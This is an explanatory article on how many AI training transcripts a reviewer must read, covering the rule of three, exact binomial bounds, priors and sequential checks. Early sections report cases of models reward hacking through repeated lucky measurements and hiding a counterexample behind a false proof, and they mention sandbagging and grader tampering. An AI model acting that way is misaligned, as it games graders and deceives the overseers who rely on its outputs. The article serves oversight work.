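# How Many AI Training Transcripts to Read: Zero-Failure Sample Sizes and the Rule of Three

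## What a review that finds nothing can and cannot show

Reinforcement learning is a stage of AI training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behavior that earned high scores more likely. One attempt at one task is an episode. The task might be a programming problem, a theorem to prove or a question to research, and the grader might be a set of software tests, a proof checker or a second model. Every episode leaves a transcript, which records the prompt, the model's reasoning and output, and its calls to tools such as a command line, and their results.

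A developer typically has the model attempt each task in a large collection many times, because the training algorithm learns from the difference between attempts that scored well and attempts that scored badly. The algorithm then updates the model, and the next batch of attempts begins. No person needs to be present, and a modern run can produce millions of transcripts, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaved has to rely on a sample.

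### Why people read training transcripts

A score shows how well an attempt met the grader's standard but very little about how the model got there, so a good score can come from reward hacking. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines reward hacking as when models "game" rules or objectives in unintended ways, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model running the same code repeatedly to get a low reading. The model's own notes included the phrase "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". In training, a grader that received only the final number would score this as progress even though the code had not improved, and the algorithm would make the trick more likely next time.

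Reviews can find problems other than reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model) describes a review of a sample of behavior from various stages of training. Using two analysis tools, Clio and Docent, the reviewers found reward hacking and also episodes in which Anthropic had accidentally set the model an impossible task.

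One of those episodes shows why it helps to read the whole transcript. The model was asked to prove that an inequality holds for all real numbers x, y and z. In its reasoning, it tried x = y = z = −1, found that the left side was 18 and the right side was 0, and concluded that the theorem was false. It then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the counterexample. The final answer alone would have looked like an ordinary failed proof. The full transcript revealed a fault in the training setup, which Anthropic could repair, and showed that the model had concealed something it had worked out, which is harder to repair.

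Reviewers have found similar material in later models. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) discusses a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 left something out of its answer and appeared to recognize the omission as deception. Anthropic has since given these reviews their own heading, "Training data review", in a May 2026 system card.

### Why zero cases does not mean a rate of zero

All these reviews found something. Suppose instead that a reviewer picks 100 transcripts at random, looks for one behavior, and finds no case of it. What has the reviewer learned?

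The reviewer wants to know the true rate, which is the share of all the episodes that show the behavior, but has only the observed rate in the sample, which is 0 out of 100. *single event*, a statistical note hosted at the University of York, points out that zero is the natural best guess at the true rate. But an event that nobody has seen yet may still happen, so the guess needs a margin of uncertainty.

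A reviewer can read 100 transcripts and find nothing even when a behavior occurs in 1 of every 100 episodes. If the run is so large that removing a few transcripts makes no difference, each transcript the reviewer draws at random has a 99% chance of being free of the behavior. The chance that all 100 are free of it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a hundred reviewers each drew their own sample of 100, around 37 of them would accurately report that they had found nothing, even though a run of a million episodes would contain the behavior in 10,000 of them.

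The same multiplication gives the chance of a clean sample for other rates.

| True rate | Cases to expect in 100 transcripts, on average | Chance that a random sample of 100 has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 2 in 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 in 100 | 3 | 4.8% |
| 5 in 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 in 100 | 10 | 0.003% |

A clean sample of 100 is strong evidence against the rates in the bottom rows. If the behavior occurred in one episode out of ten, a clean sample would be extremely unlikely, so the reviewer can reasonably dismiss that rate. But the sample is very little evidence against the rate in the top row, 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of 100 would be clean nine times out of ten.

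The reviewer has to draw a line somewhere between the two, and by convention it goes at the rate where the chance of a clean sample falls to 5%. For 100 transcripts, that rate is just under 3%. Statisticians call it the upper bound, the highest rate that the clean review does not rule out. The 5% is the accepted chance of error, and its complement, 95%, is the confidence level, which describes how often the method gives a true bound over repeated samples. If the true rate were above 3%, a sample of 100 would come up clean less than 5% of the time, so the method would lead the reviewer to report a false "at most 3%" less than 5% of the time. A reviewer who wants to be wrong less often can put the line at 1%, which raises the confidence level to 99% and the upper bound from the same 100 transcripts to about 4.5%.

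An upper bound is a ceiling. The true rate may sit far below it, and may be zero.

### Where the rule of three comes from

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed*, an article on medical risk, describes the same problem with the same numbers. A hospital short of beds with heart monitors puts low-risk patients who might be having a heart attack in ordinary ward beds. After six months and 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. This indicates that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is zero. By the arithmetic in the table, if the risk were 2%, the hospital would still have had about a 13% chance of seeing no cardiac arrests in those 100 patients.

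Medical statistics has a shortcut for such cases, the rule of three: after n observations with no event, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to two publications, a short note by T. A. Louis in *The American Statistician* in 1981 and an article by J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. (A "zero-numerator problem" is their name for the whole situation: the event could happen, but the count on top of the fraction is still 0.)

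The standard formula for a confidence interval fails when the count is zero. It calculates the margin of error from the observed rate, so a rate of zero gives a margin of zero, and a student who applied it to ten clean observations would conclude that the event never happens. Louis's note addressed this problem with an upper limit that is easy to compute, presented as a classroom example. The limit can be expressed as a number of cases in a second experiment of the same size. After 100 clean transcripts, the 95% limit corresponds to about three cases in the next 100. Louis observed that most people, when asked for a limit, name one close to the 95% limit, so the convention is apparently close to ordinary caution.

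*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote for doctors, is about the error of answering yes to the question in its title. Their examples, as Winkler and colleagues retell them, include a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial that found no major side effects, and an airline that has never had a fatality. The most instructive example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make a scan readable. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction.

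Finding no reactions in 167 patients gives a doctor almost no evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time. A developer has the same problem when comparing a clean sample from a new training run with an old run in which the behavior was already rare.

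Twelve years later, some surgeons had still not learned this lesson. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was addressed to them. It applied the rule of three to well-known published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that cost the patient a limb or their life. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which imply series of about 750 and 25 patients respectively.

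A surgeon with 25 clean operations had not ruled out that one patient in nine would die or lose a limb. Eypasch and colleagues therefore thought it premature, "or even irresponsible", to declare an operation the method of choice based on a single study. They also explained that a small series has a high upper bound because it contains little information, not because its surgeon is more dangerous than a colleague with a longer record. Similarly, if one reviewer reads 50 transcripts from a run, another reads 5,000, and neither finds a failure, the first reviewer's upper bound is higher even though both are looking at the same model.

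The same arithmetic applies to surgical patients and training episodes, but it depends on how the observations were chosen and whether the reader can recognize a case.

### What to fix before reading the first transcript

The calculation depends on three decisions, and a reviewer who settles them only after reading the transcripts can make almost any result look clean.

"Nothing concerning" is too vague to define the behavior being counted. In the false theorem example, a reviewer counting reward hacking might pass over the transcript, since the model exploited no flaw in the proof checker. A reviewer counting episodes in which the model hides a known problem from the user would have to record a case. The two could therefore report different counts, zero and one, from the same sample. Reviewers should write down the definition beforehand and decide how to treat the borderline cases they can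 foresee. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a single awkward transcript in a clean sample will be strongly tempted to decide that it doesn't qualify.

A review's result applies only to the set of episodes from which the reviewer drew the sample, such as every episode in the run, the coding tasks, or the last week of training. The choice of set matters because reinforcement learning changes the model as it goes, and a trick that is absent early on may be common later, once the algorithm has rewarded it a few times. It is also easy to apply a result to the wrong set. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic on a random sample of 1,000 transcripts that a model graded for refusals and for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Those transcripts came from evaluations of dangerous capabilities, on several versions of the model, so the sample can support conclusions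 about those evaluations but cannot put a bound on anything the model did in its training episodes.

How many transcripts a reviewer needs to read depends on the lowest rate of the behavior that would matter. A developer may tolerate clumsy code comments at a rate of 1 in 100 but want to know about tampering with the grader even at 1 in 100,000. Statistics cannot set this rate, because it depends on how much harm one case does and how fast training would spread the behavior. A post on the BMJ's blog site explains that if a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of 1,000 patients, a trial needs 3,000 subjects to have a 95% chance of observing even one. A reviewer who cares about a rate of 1 in 1,000 but has time for only 100 transcripts should know before starting that, at exactly that rate, the review would find nothing about nine times out of ten.

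## Calculating how many transcripts to read

Once a reviewer has chosen a behavior, a set of episodes and the lowest rate that would matter, they can calculate the sample size from just two numbers. The first is that lowest rate, called the target rate, p. The second is the accepted chance of error, α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

### From a target rate to a sample size

At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance of a clean sample of 100 was 0.99^100. For any rate p and any sample size n, the same multiplication gives (1 − p)^n. (It assumes that the run is very large and that the reader recognizes every case.)

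The reviewer wants that probability to be no higher than α:

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

The unknown n is an exponent, so the next step is to take the natural logarithm, ln, of both sides, which turns the power into a multiplication: n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln α. Since 1 − p is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

The result is almost never a whole number, and the reviewer should always round it up. For a target of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, dividing ln 0.05 (−2.9957) by ln 0.99 (−0.01005) gives 298.07, so the reviewer needs 299 transcripts. At a rate of 1 in 100, the chance of a clean sample is 5.004% with 298 transcripts, just over the 5% limit, and 4.95% with 299.

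A single calculation at the target rate is enough, because a sample large enough for that rate is also large enough for every higher rate. A more common behavior is less likely to be missing from the sample.

### Why the answer is close to 3 divided by the rate

Election auditors, like transcript reviewers, must decide how large a sample to check. They recount randomly chosen precincts by hand and want to check enough of them to be reasonably sure of catching large-scale tampering. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, derived the rule of three for this purpose, following an analysis by B. D. Jovanovic and P. S. Levy. The derivation replaces each logarithm in the formula with a simpler approximation.

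The first replacement is −3 for ln 0.05, which is really −2.9957. This is a lucky accident of the 95% convention, and Rivest calls it "so very nice". The second is −p for ln(1 − p), which works because the two are nearly equal when p is small. At p = 0.1 the logarithm is −0.1054, at p = 0.01 it is −0.01005, and at p = 0.001 it is −0.0010005. After both replacements, the formula becomes −3 / −p, or

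n ≈ 3/p

Turned around, the same relation gives the highest rate that n clean transcripts leave standing, p ≈ 3/n.

Both replacements make 3/p slightly higher than the exact answer, always, because 3 is slightly more than 2.9957 and p is slightly less than −ln(1 − p). A reviewer who uses 3/p reads 300 transcripts instead of 299 for a target of 1 in 100, and 3,000 instead of 2,995 for a target of 1 in 1,000.

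Rivest also gives a way to remember the rule without the algebra. The sample should be large enough to contain three cases on average if cases occur at the target rate, because such a sample will contain at least one case about 95% of the time.

The three in the rule of three is an upper limit on the average number of cases in a sample of the same size. The actual count varies around its average, so a limit on the count has to be higher. For this reason, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to the claim that three is a reasonable upper limit on the number of cases in a second sample of the same size after a clean first one. They calculate that this limit carries between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and they suggest four instead. If a reviewer reads 500 clean transcripts and then finds four cases in the next 500, the result is surprising,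 but less so than the rule of three might suggest.

### Sample sizes for common targets

The table gives the exact number of transcripts to read for four target rates and four confidence levels, calculated as ln α / ln(1 − p). Every figure assumes that the review finds no cases.

| Target rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
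| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |
| Multiplier (divide by p) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The last row gives the number that replaces the 3 in the rule of three at each confidence level. Each multiplier is the natural logarithm of α without its minus sign. Three of them are rounded down (the multiplier for 99% is 4.605 before rounding), so a reviewer who uses them may read a few transcripts too few. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, 4.6/p gives 4,600 transcripts, but the exact figure is 4,603. Rivest avoids this by rounding 4.6 up to a "Rule of Five", which is easier to remember but requires about 9% more reading.

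Raising the confidence level adds much less reading than looking for a rarer failure. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts the accepted chance of error by a factor of 50 but takes only 2.3 times as many transcripts. Making the target failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% confidence takes 6,905 transcripts, but ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 23,025 even at 90%.

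The difference comes from the formula, in which the sample size grows with the logarithm of 1/α but in direct proportion to 1/p. Cutting the chance of error, α, by a factor of ten always adds about 2.3/p transcripts, while cutting the target rate, p, by a factor of ten multiplies the sample size by ten.

If a person needs five minutes to read each transcript, a target of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes about 25 hours. A target of 1 in 1,000 takes about 250 hours, or six working weeks, and 1 in 10,000 takes more than a year. A target of 1 in 1,000,000 would take one person about 125 years, so a developer who cares about very rare behavior cannot reach such a target by hiring a few more readers.

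### Planning for a review that finds something

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, advises anyone planning such a sample to "hope for the best", meaning no events at all. Reviewers do have to hope, because the sample sizes in the table protect them against a false clean result but do not make a clean result likely.

A review of 2,995 transcripts, the number needed for a target of 1 in 1,000, can find a case even when the true rate is well below the target. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the target, the review will find no cases only about 22% of the time. Even if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target, roughly one review in four will find at least one case.

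One way around this is to plan a larger sample and allow one case in it. For the same target and confidence level, that takes 4,742 transcripts, about 58% more. The reviewer has to choose this plan at the start, because someone who sets out to read 2,995, finds one case, and then extends the review to 4,742 gets two chances to pass. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, they would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

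### From a finished review to its upper bound

Often the reading is already done and the reviewer wants to know what it supports. The starting point is the same equation, (1 − p)^n = α, but now n is known and p is not. Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = α^(1/n), so the exact upper bound is

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a review of 500 transcripts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 - 0.05^(1/500) = 1 - 0.99403 = 0.597%, or about 1 in 167. The rule of three gives 3/500, or 0.6%. The spreadsheet formula for the exact bound is =1-0.05^(1/500).

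The same 500 transcripts give different upper bounds on the behavior's rate at other confidence levels: 0.46% at 90% confidence, 0.92% at 99%, and 1.37% at 99.9%. The reviewer should choose the confidence level and define the behavior before reading.

A common mistake is to report that 500 clean transcripts put the rate below 1 in 500. If the rate were exactly 1 in 500, a sample of 500 would be clean about 37% of the time, so the claim has only about 63% confidence. Scholz makes this point about the similar habit of estimating the rate as 1/(n + 1) after n trials with no events, as if the first event were about to happen. He finds this "not entirely unreasonable" as an estimate, but it is too low by a factor of about three as an upper bound.

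The exact formula is a special case of a much older method. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) showed how to calculate limits on a proportion that contain the true value in a stated percentage of repeated samples. They also supplied charts for planning sample sizes. In the one-sided form that Scholz sets out, the upper limit after x cases is the rate p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer cases is exactly α. When x is zero, that chance is (1 − p)^n, and setting it equal to α gives the bound p = 1 − α^(1/n).

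The method still works when a review finds one or more cases. One case in 500 transcripts gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.95%, compared with 0.6% for none. The bound can no longer be calculated by taking a single root, but a spreadsheet can calculate it with the function BETAINV(0.95, x + 1, n − x), where x is the number of cases found and n is the number of transcripts read.

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson limits "exact" because the true confidence never falls below the stated level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes them as by far the most widely used exact limits and says that some regulatory authorities require exact methods. Because of this guarantee, exact limits tend to be wider than approximate ones.

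The score method, a popular approximation, gives a lower bound than the exact method does. It aims to be right about 95% of the time on average across possible rates. After 500 clean transcripts, its one-sided upper bound is 0.54%, compared with the exact 0.597%. But if the true rate were 0.54%, a sample of 500 would be clean 6.7% of the time, so the real confidence there is about 93%. Tuyl and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson is the only popular method without prior probabilities that leads to the rule of three. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for rare and harmful events, because an average over all possible rates is of little use to someone who needs a bound on one risk. The same reasoning applies to a rare failure in training.

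### Where the rule of three is inaccurate

The rule of three is least accurate for small samples. It replaces ln(1 − p) with −p, which works only when the failure rate p is small, and a small sample with no failures can't rule out high rates.

| Clean transcripts | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 8% |
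| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.597% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Writers disagree about how large a sample the rule of three needs. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 observations but see no substantial difference from the exact calculation even at 20. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) applies it to a sample of 20, in an example where a proofreader finds no typos in 20 pages. Scholz uses it only for samples of about 100 or more. These recommendations differ only because the writers accept different amounts of error. In every row the error is on the cautious side, since 3/n overstates the highest rate consistent with the sample. With only two transcripts, it gives an impossible rate of 150%.

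*A Look at the Rule of Three* (1997), by Jovanovic and Levy, examined the rule's validity in small samples and proposed alternatives. According to Winkler and colleagues, one of these is 3/(n + 1), which Jovanovic and Levy derived with a Bayesian argument. It gives 27.3% for 10 transcripts and 9.7% for 30, both closer to the exact bound than 3/n.

Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) in a letter about the article by Winkler and colleagues. He found the formula by trial and error, and it comes within 1% of the exact bound for samples of more than three. It can err on the less cautious side, though. For 10 transcripts it gives 25.6%, slightly below the exact bound.

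A third repair keeps the first replacement and drops the second. In *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023) studied the reverse problem, in which every trial succeeds and the question is how low the success rate could be. Applied to failures, their upper bound is 1 − e^(−3/n), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For 10 transcripts it gives 25.9%, which matches the exact bound to one decimal place, and it never falls below the exact bound. They recommend it for samples smaller than 1,054. At that size, it differs from 3/n by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

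Browne wanted a rule that people could use without a computer, because few nonstatisticians know the exact formula. In his letter, he mistakenly gave that formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), using the confidence level (0.95) instead of the chance of error (0.05). Winkler and colleagues corrected the formula in their reply and argued that nobody needed a simple rule any more because computers were so easy to come by.

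This mistake is a good argument for keeping the rule of three. For 500 clean transcripts, the mistaken formula gives an upper bound of about 0.01%, which is 58 times too low. A reviewer who remembers that the answer should be near 3/500, or 0.6%, would notice at once. It is sensible to report the exact bound and use 3/n to check it.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

Two people can read the same 500 clean transcripts, both work at 95% confidence, and correctly report different upper bounds on the failure rate, 0.60% and 0.74%. The first figure is a one-sided bound, which assigns the full 5% chance of error to the upper limit. The second comes from a two-sided interval, which assigns 2.5% to each limit.

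A one-sided limit bounds only how high the rate could be, so the whole 5% chance of error is allowed there. A two-sided interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The York note, *single event*, follows this practice and sets the upper limit at the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of no events. Since ln 0.025 is −3.69, the upper limit rises from 3.0/n to 3.7/n.

When the count is zero, the lower end of the interval is also zero. No true rate can be below that, so the 2.5% chance of error allowed at the lower end is never used. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95%" interval the company's statistics program, Prism, prints in this case therefore gives 97.5% confidence.

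Scholz sees little sense in two-sided intervals when the concern is a small risk. He calculates that they require 23% more observations, all of them clean, to reach the same upper bound as one-sided intervals. For a target of 1 in 100, that means 368 transcripts instead of 299.

The one-sided limit is better for a clean review, because the reviewer only needs to know how common the behavior could be. Many programs report the two-sided limit by default, so a written result should include "one-sided" or "two-sided" next to the confidence level. If a past clean review used a two-sided 95% limit, dividing it by 1.23 gives approximately the one-sided 95% limit.

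## Stating what the result means

After 500 clean transcripts, a reviewer can report with 95% confidence that the behavior occurs in at most 0.6% of episodes. Most readers will mistake this for the claim that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.6%, which can be badly wrong.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

Suppose a developer reads 299 random transcripts from each of 100 training runs. In some runs the behavior occurs in exactly 1% of episodes, and in the others it never occurs. If a review finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the behavior's rate is just under 1%, which is wrong if the run has the behavior. A review of a run with the behavior has a 4.95% chance of finding no cases, which is within the 5% error rate that a 95% method allows.

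The developer, though, sees only the clean reviews and wants to know how many are wrong. That depends on how many runs had the behavior.

| Runs with the behavior, out of 100 | Clean reviews to expect | Clean reviews with a false bound | Share of clean reviews that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.2 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 4.7% |
| 95 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 48% |

The confidence level is the same in every row, and fewer than 5 of the 100 reviews in each row give a false bound. But in the last row, the bound from a clean review is almost as likely to be false as true. Turning a confidence level into the probability that a bound is true requires an assumption about how common the behavior was likely to be before the reading began.

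### Adding a prior

Bayesian statistics makes that starting point explicit. The reviewer assigns a plausibility to every possible rate p, which gives the prior distribution. The reviewer then multiplies each plausibility by (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean sample at that rate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, which does support a statement such as "the rate has a 95% probability of being below b".

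The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean transcripts, the posterior probability that the rate is above b is then (1 − b)^(n+1). This equals the chance that n + 1 transcripts are all clean when the rate is b, so a uniform prior has exactly the same effect as one extra clean transcript. For 500 transcripts, the 95% upper limit is 0.596%, compared with the exact confidence bound of 0.597%. Someone who considered all rates equally plausible beforehand could therefore read the rule of three as a probability of about 95% that the rate is below 3/n.

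Hardly anyone believes a uniform prior. Winkler and colleagues point out that it assigns half of its probability to rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. For grader tampering, it implies an even chance that the model tampers in more than half of episodes, and a reviewer could check for tampering that frequent with fewer than 500 transcripts.

The Jeffreys prior is another common choice for people who want to assume as little as possible. It puts most of its weight near 0 and near 100%. A clean sample eliminates the upper end and leaves the weight near zero, so the 95% limit falls to about 1.9/n, or 0.38% for 500 transcripts. That limit would be too low as a 95% confidence bound, because at a true rate of 1.9/n a sample is clean about 15% of the time.

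A more extreme U shape gives a still lower limit. Winkler and colleagues found that symmetrical priors of this family gave 95% limits from almost zero to 1.8% for the 167 patients who received the new contrast agent, and from almost zero to 23.8% for a sample of 10. In many problems the data outweigh a vague prior, but with a count of zero the choice of prior can decide the answer. A reviewer who picks one of these priors "to be objective" is therefore still making a judgment.

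Winkler and colleagues conclude that the analyst should put real knowledge into the prior. In the contrast agent example, they set the prior's average at the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no reactions, the 95% limit was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. When they varied the prior's strength over a wide range but kept the same average, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

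However, most of that reassurance came from the prior. By the same formulas, the new agent had about an 89% chance of being safer than the old one before anyone had received it, and the 167 patients raised this only to 96%. Relying this heavily on the prior is reasonable if chemists have good grounds to expect the two agents to behave alike. A developer might build a similar prior from earlier training runs, but a new run often has new tasks and new graders, and one exploitable grader can make a previously rare trick common. Developers who use an informative prior should report it and the ordinary bound next to the result, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the prior.

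Winkler and colleagues also show that a high estimate is not always the cautious one, because it can make a bad outcome look less likely. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, tested positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and so far the test had given no false positives. With the rule of three's upper bound for that rate, 3/13,000, her chance of having the disorder came out just under 2%. With their best estimate of the rate, 1/14,000, it was 5.3%.

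Reporting an upper bound is cautious only when overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it. That is true for the rate of reward hacking, but not for the false-alarm rate of an automated monitor, because overestimating that rate makes every alarm easier to dismiss.

### A cautious bound or a best guess

Another objection to 3/n is that it is a poor estimate. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* argues that a hospital wants to know the likely risk as well as the worst case. The paper proposes estimating the risk as x/n when x events occur in n trials, and as 2/(5n) when none occur. The second formula approximates a method that minimizes the largest expected error. For 500 clean transcripts, it gives 0.08%.

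The same 500 transcripts therefore support several different numbers, depending on the question.

| Calculation for 500 clean transcripts | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 0.597% |
| 95% limit, uniform prior | 0.596% |
| 95% limit, Jeffreys prior | 0.38% |
| Average of the posterior, uniform prior | 0.20% |
| Average of the posterior, Jeffreys prior | 0.10% |
| Glasgow estimate, 2/(5n) | 0.08% |

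The Glasgow researchers want a single figure for comparing an old procedure with a new one. In one of their examples, a hospital had two serious incidents in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a radiologist to check an X-ray before each tube was used, and the next 125 insertions had no serious incidents. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, which is too high to show whether the check helped. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they read as a reduction in risk.

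But if the X-ray check had made no difference, all 125 insertions would still have gone well about 61% of the time. This weakness is general, because the formula gives an estimate below the old rate for any clean sample larger than 0.4 divided by that rate. If an earlier training run showed a behavior in 1 of every 100 episodes, 41 clean transcripts from the next run would count as an improvement under the formula, even though an unchanged model would produce them 66% of the time.

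This does not count as an improvement under the rule of three, nor should it. The rule gives an upper bound, not an estimate, and the Glasgow researchers describe it as a worst case. Their formula is more useful to someone who must choose between two options now and needs a plausible figure for each. They are also right that worst cases compound, so a developer who adds up the upper bounds for ten behaviors gets a total that is far too pessimistic.

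### How often a review comes back clean

A clean result is also more informative when the reader knows how likely it was at different failure rates. A sample sized for a target of 1 in 1,000 has about a 22% chance of being clean if the true rate is half the target. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, Chang (2026) gives matching figures for a target of 1 in 100 and 299 observations, with a 22.3% chance at half the target and 4.95% at the target. These figures are exact, and Chang checked them with 50,000 simulated repetitions per setting.

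If a sample is just large enough to rule out any given target failure rate at 95% confidence, the chance of finding no failures in it is approximately 0.05^(true rate / target rate).

| True rate | Chance of a clean review |
|---|---|
| Twice the target | 0.25% |
| The target | 5% |
| Half the target | 22% |
| A fifth of the target | 55% |
| A tenth of the target | 74% |
| A hundredth of the target | 97% |

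A clean review is about 15 times as likely when the behavior's true rate is a tenth of the target as when it equals the target, so it distinguishes those two rates well. It barely distinguishes a tenth of the target from zero, because a run that never shows the behavior is only 1.35 times as likely to pass as one that shows it at a tenth of the target.

### When the review finds a case

If the reviewer finds one case, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7. When samples contain 4.7 cases on average, a reviewer would find one or none only 5% of the time, just as a reviewer would find none only 5% of the time when the average is 3. The 4.7 comes from solving e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05 for λ.

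| Cases found | 95% numerator | Upper bound after 500 transcripts | Reading needed for the same bound, compared with a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.60% | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.95% | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 6.3 | 1.26% | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1.55% | 2.6 times |

Finding one case in 500 transcripts modestly raises the upper bound on the behavior's rate and sets a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 1 in 10,000. The reviewer now knows that the behavior exists, which no number of clean transcripts could have ruled out.

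The numerators don't depend on what a case contains, so the reviewer should also look at its content. One attempt to rewrite the grader may justify stopping a run even if the upper bound is acceptable. If the case suggests that a particular task is faulty, it makes sense to read more attempts at that task. Those extra transcripts are not a random sample of the run, so neither they nor any cases found in them belong in the count.

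### Checking the result after every transcript

A reviewer can check the results partway through, for example after 200 transcripts, without harm as long as no failures have been found. In most statistical work, checking early is risky because each look is another chance to be misled.

Suppose the reviewer recalculates the upper bound, 1 − α^(1/n), after each clean transcript, and let p be the true rate. The bound is false when it is below p. Rearranging 1 − α^(1/n) < p gives (1 − p)^n < α, which is the same as

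n > ln α / ln(1 − p)

If the true failure rate is p, let N be the first whole number for which (1 − p)^N is less than α. Every bound stated before transcript N is true. A later bound, or the one at N, can be false only if the first N transcripts were all clean, which has probability (1 − p)^N. Since every false bound requires this same event, the reviewer can check the bound as often as they like and the chance of ever stating a false one stays below α.

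For example, if the true rate is 1 in 100, N is 299. A reviewer who checks after every transcript will report only true bounds through transcript 298. They can report a false bound only if they read the first 299 transcripts without finding a case, which happens 4.95% of the time.

The proof no longer works if the reviewer starts counting again after a case. Someone who wants to show that the rate is below 1 in 100 might read until a case appears, set the count back to zero, and continue until there are 299 clean transcripts in a row. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100, this reviewer will succeed within the first 1,000 transcripts about 37% of the time. With unlimited patience they always succeed, after about 1,900 transcripts on average. Even a rate of 2 in 100 would pass eventually, though it would take about 21,000. (Chang's 4.95% counts only the first 299 observations, with no second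 chances.)

Restarting is natural, especially when the data arrive in a stream. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, recorded the situations that a language-model customer-service agent met in 1,721 conversations. None of the last 179 conversations added a new situation, so they used the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 1.7% of future conversations would. They got 179 by counting back to the last new situation, which restarts the count, and they acknowledge that the 95% is only approximate when someone applies the rule after every conversation.

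In their tests the share was 0.2%, well within the bound. Their problem is also easier than a transcript review, because each discovery removes one situation from the unseen set and so lowers the rate they want to bound. In a transcript review, finding a case of reward hacking doesn't change how common reward hacking is.

If the developer repairs the fault and trains further, they can validly count again, because the new episodes come from a different model. The new count needs a fresh sample, and the report should state the number of attempts. If five successive repairs all fail and the rate stays at the target, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of the five follow-up reviews will find no failures.

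A reviewer who wants a second chance on the same run can plan for one by splitting the 5% error between two checks. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the review passes if the first 3,688 transcripts contain no cases, or if the first 5,570 contain at most one. A run at the target rate has a 2.5% chance of passing each check, so its chance of passing the review is at most 5%. For reviewers who want to check continuously and allow any number of cases, Chang recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that, with 95% confidence, they all contain the true rate.

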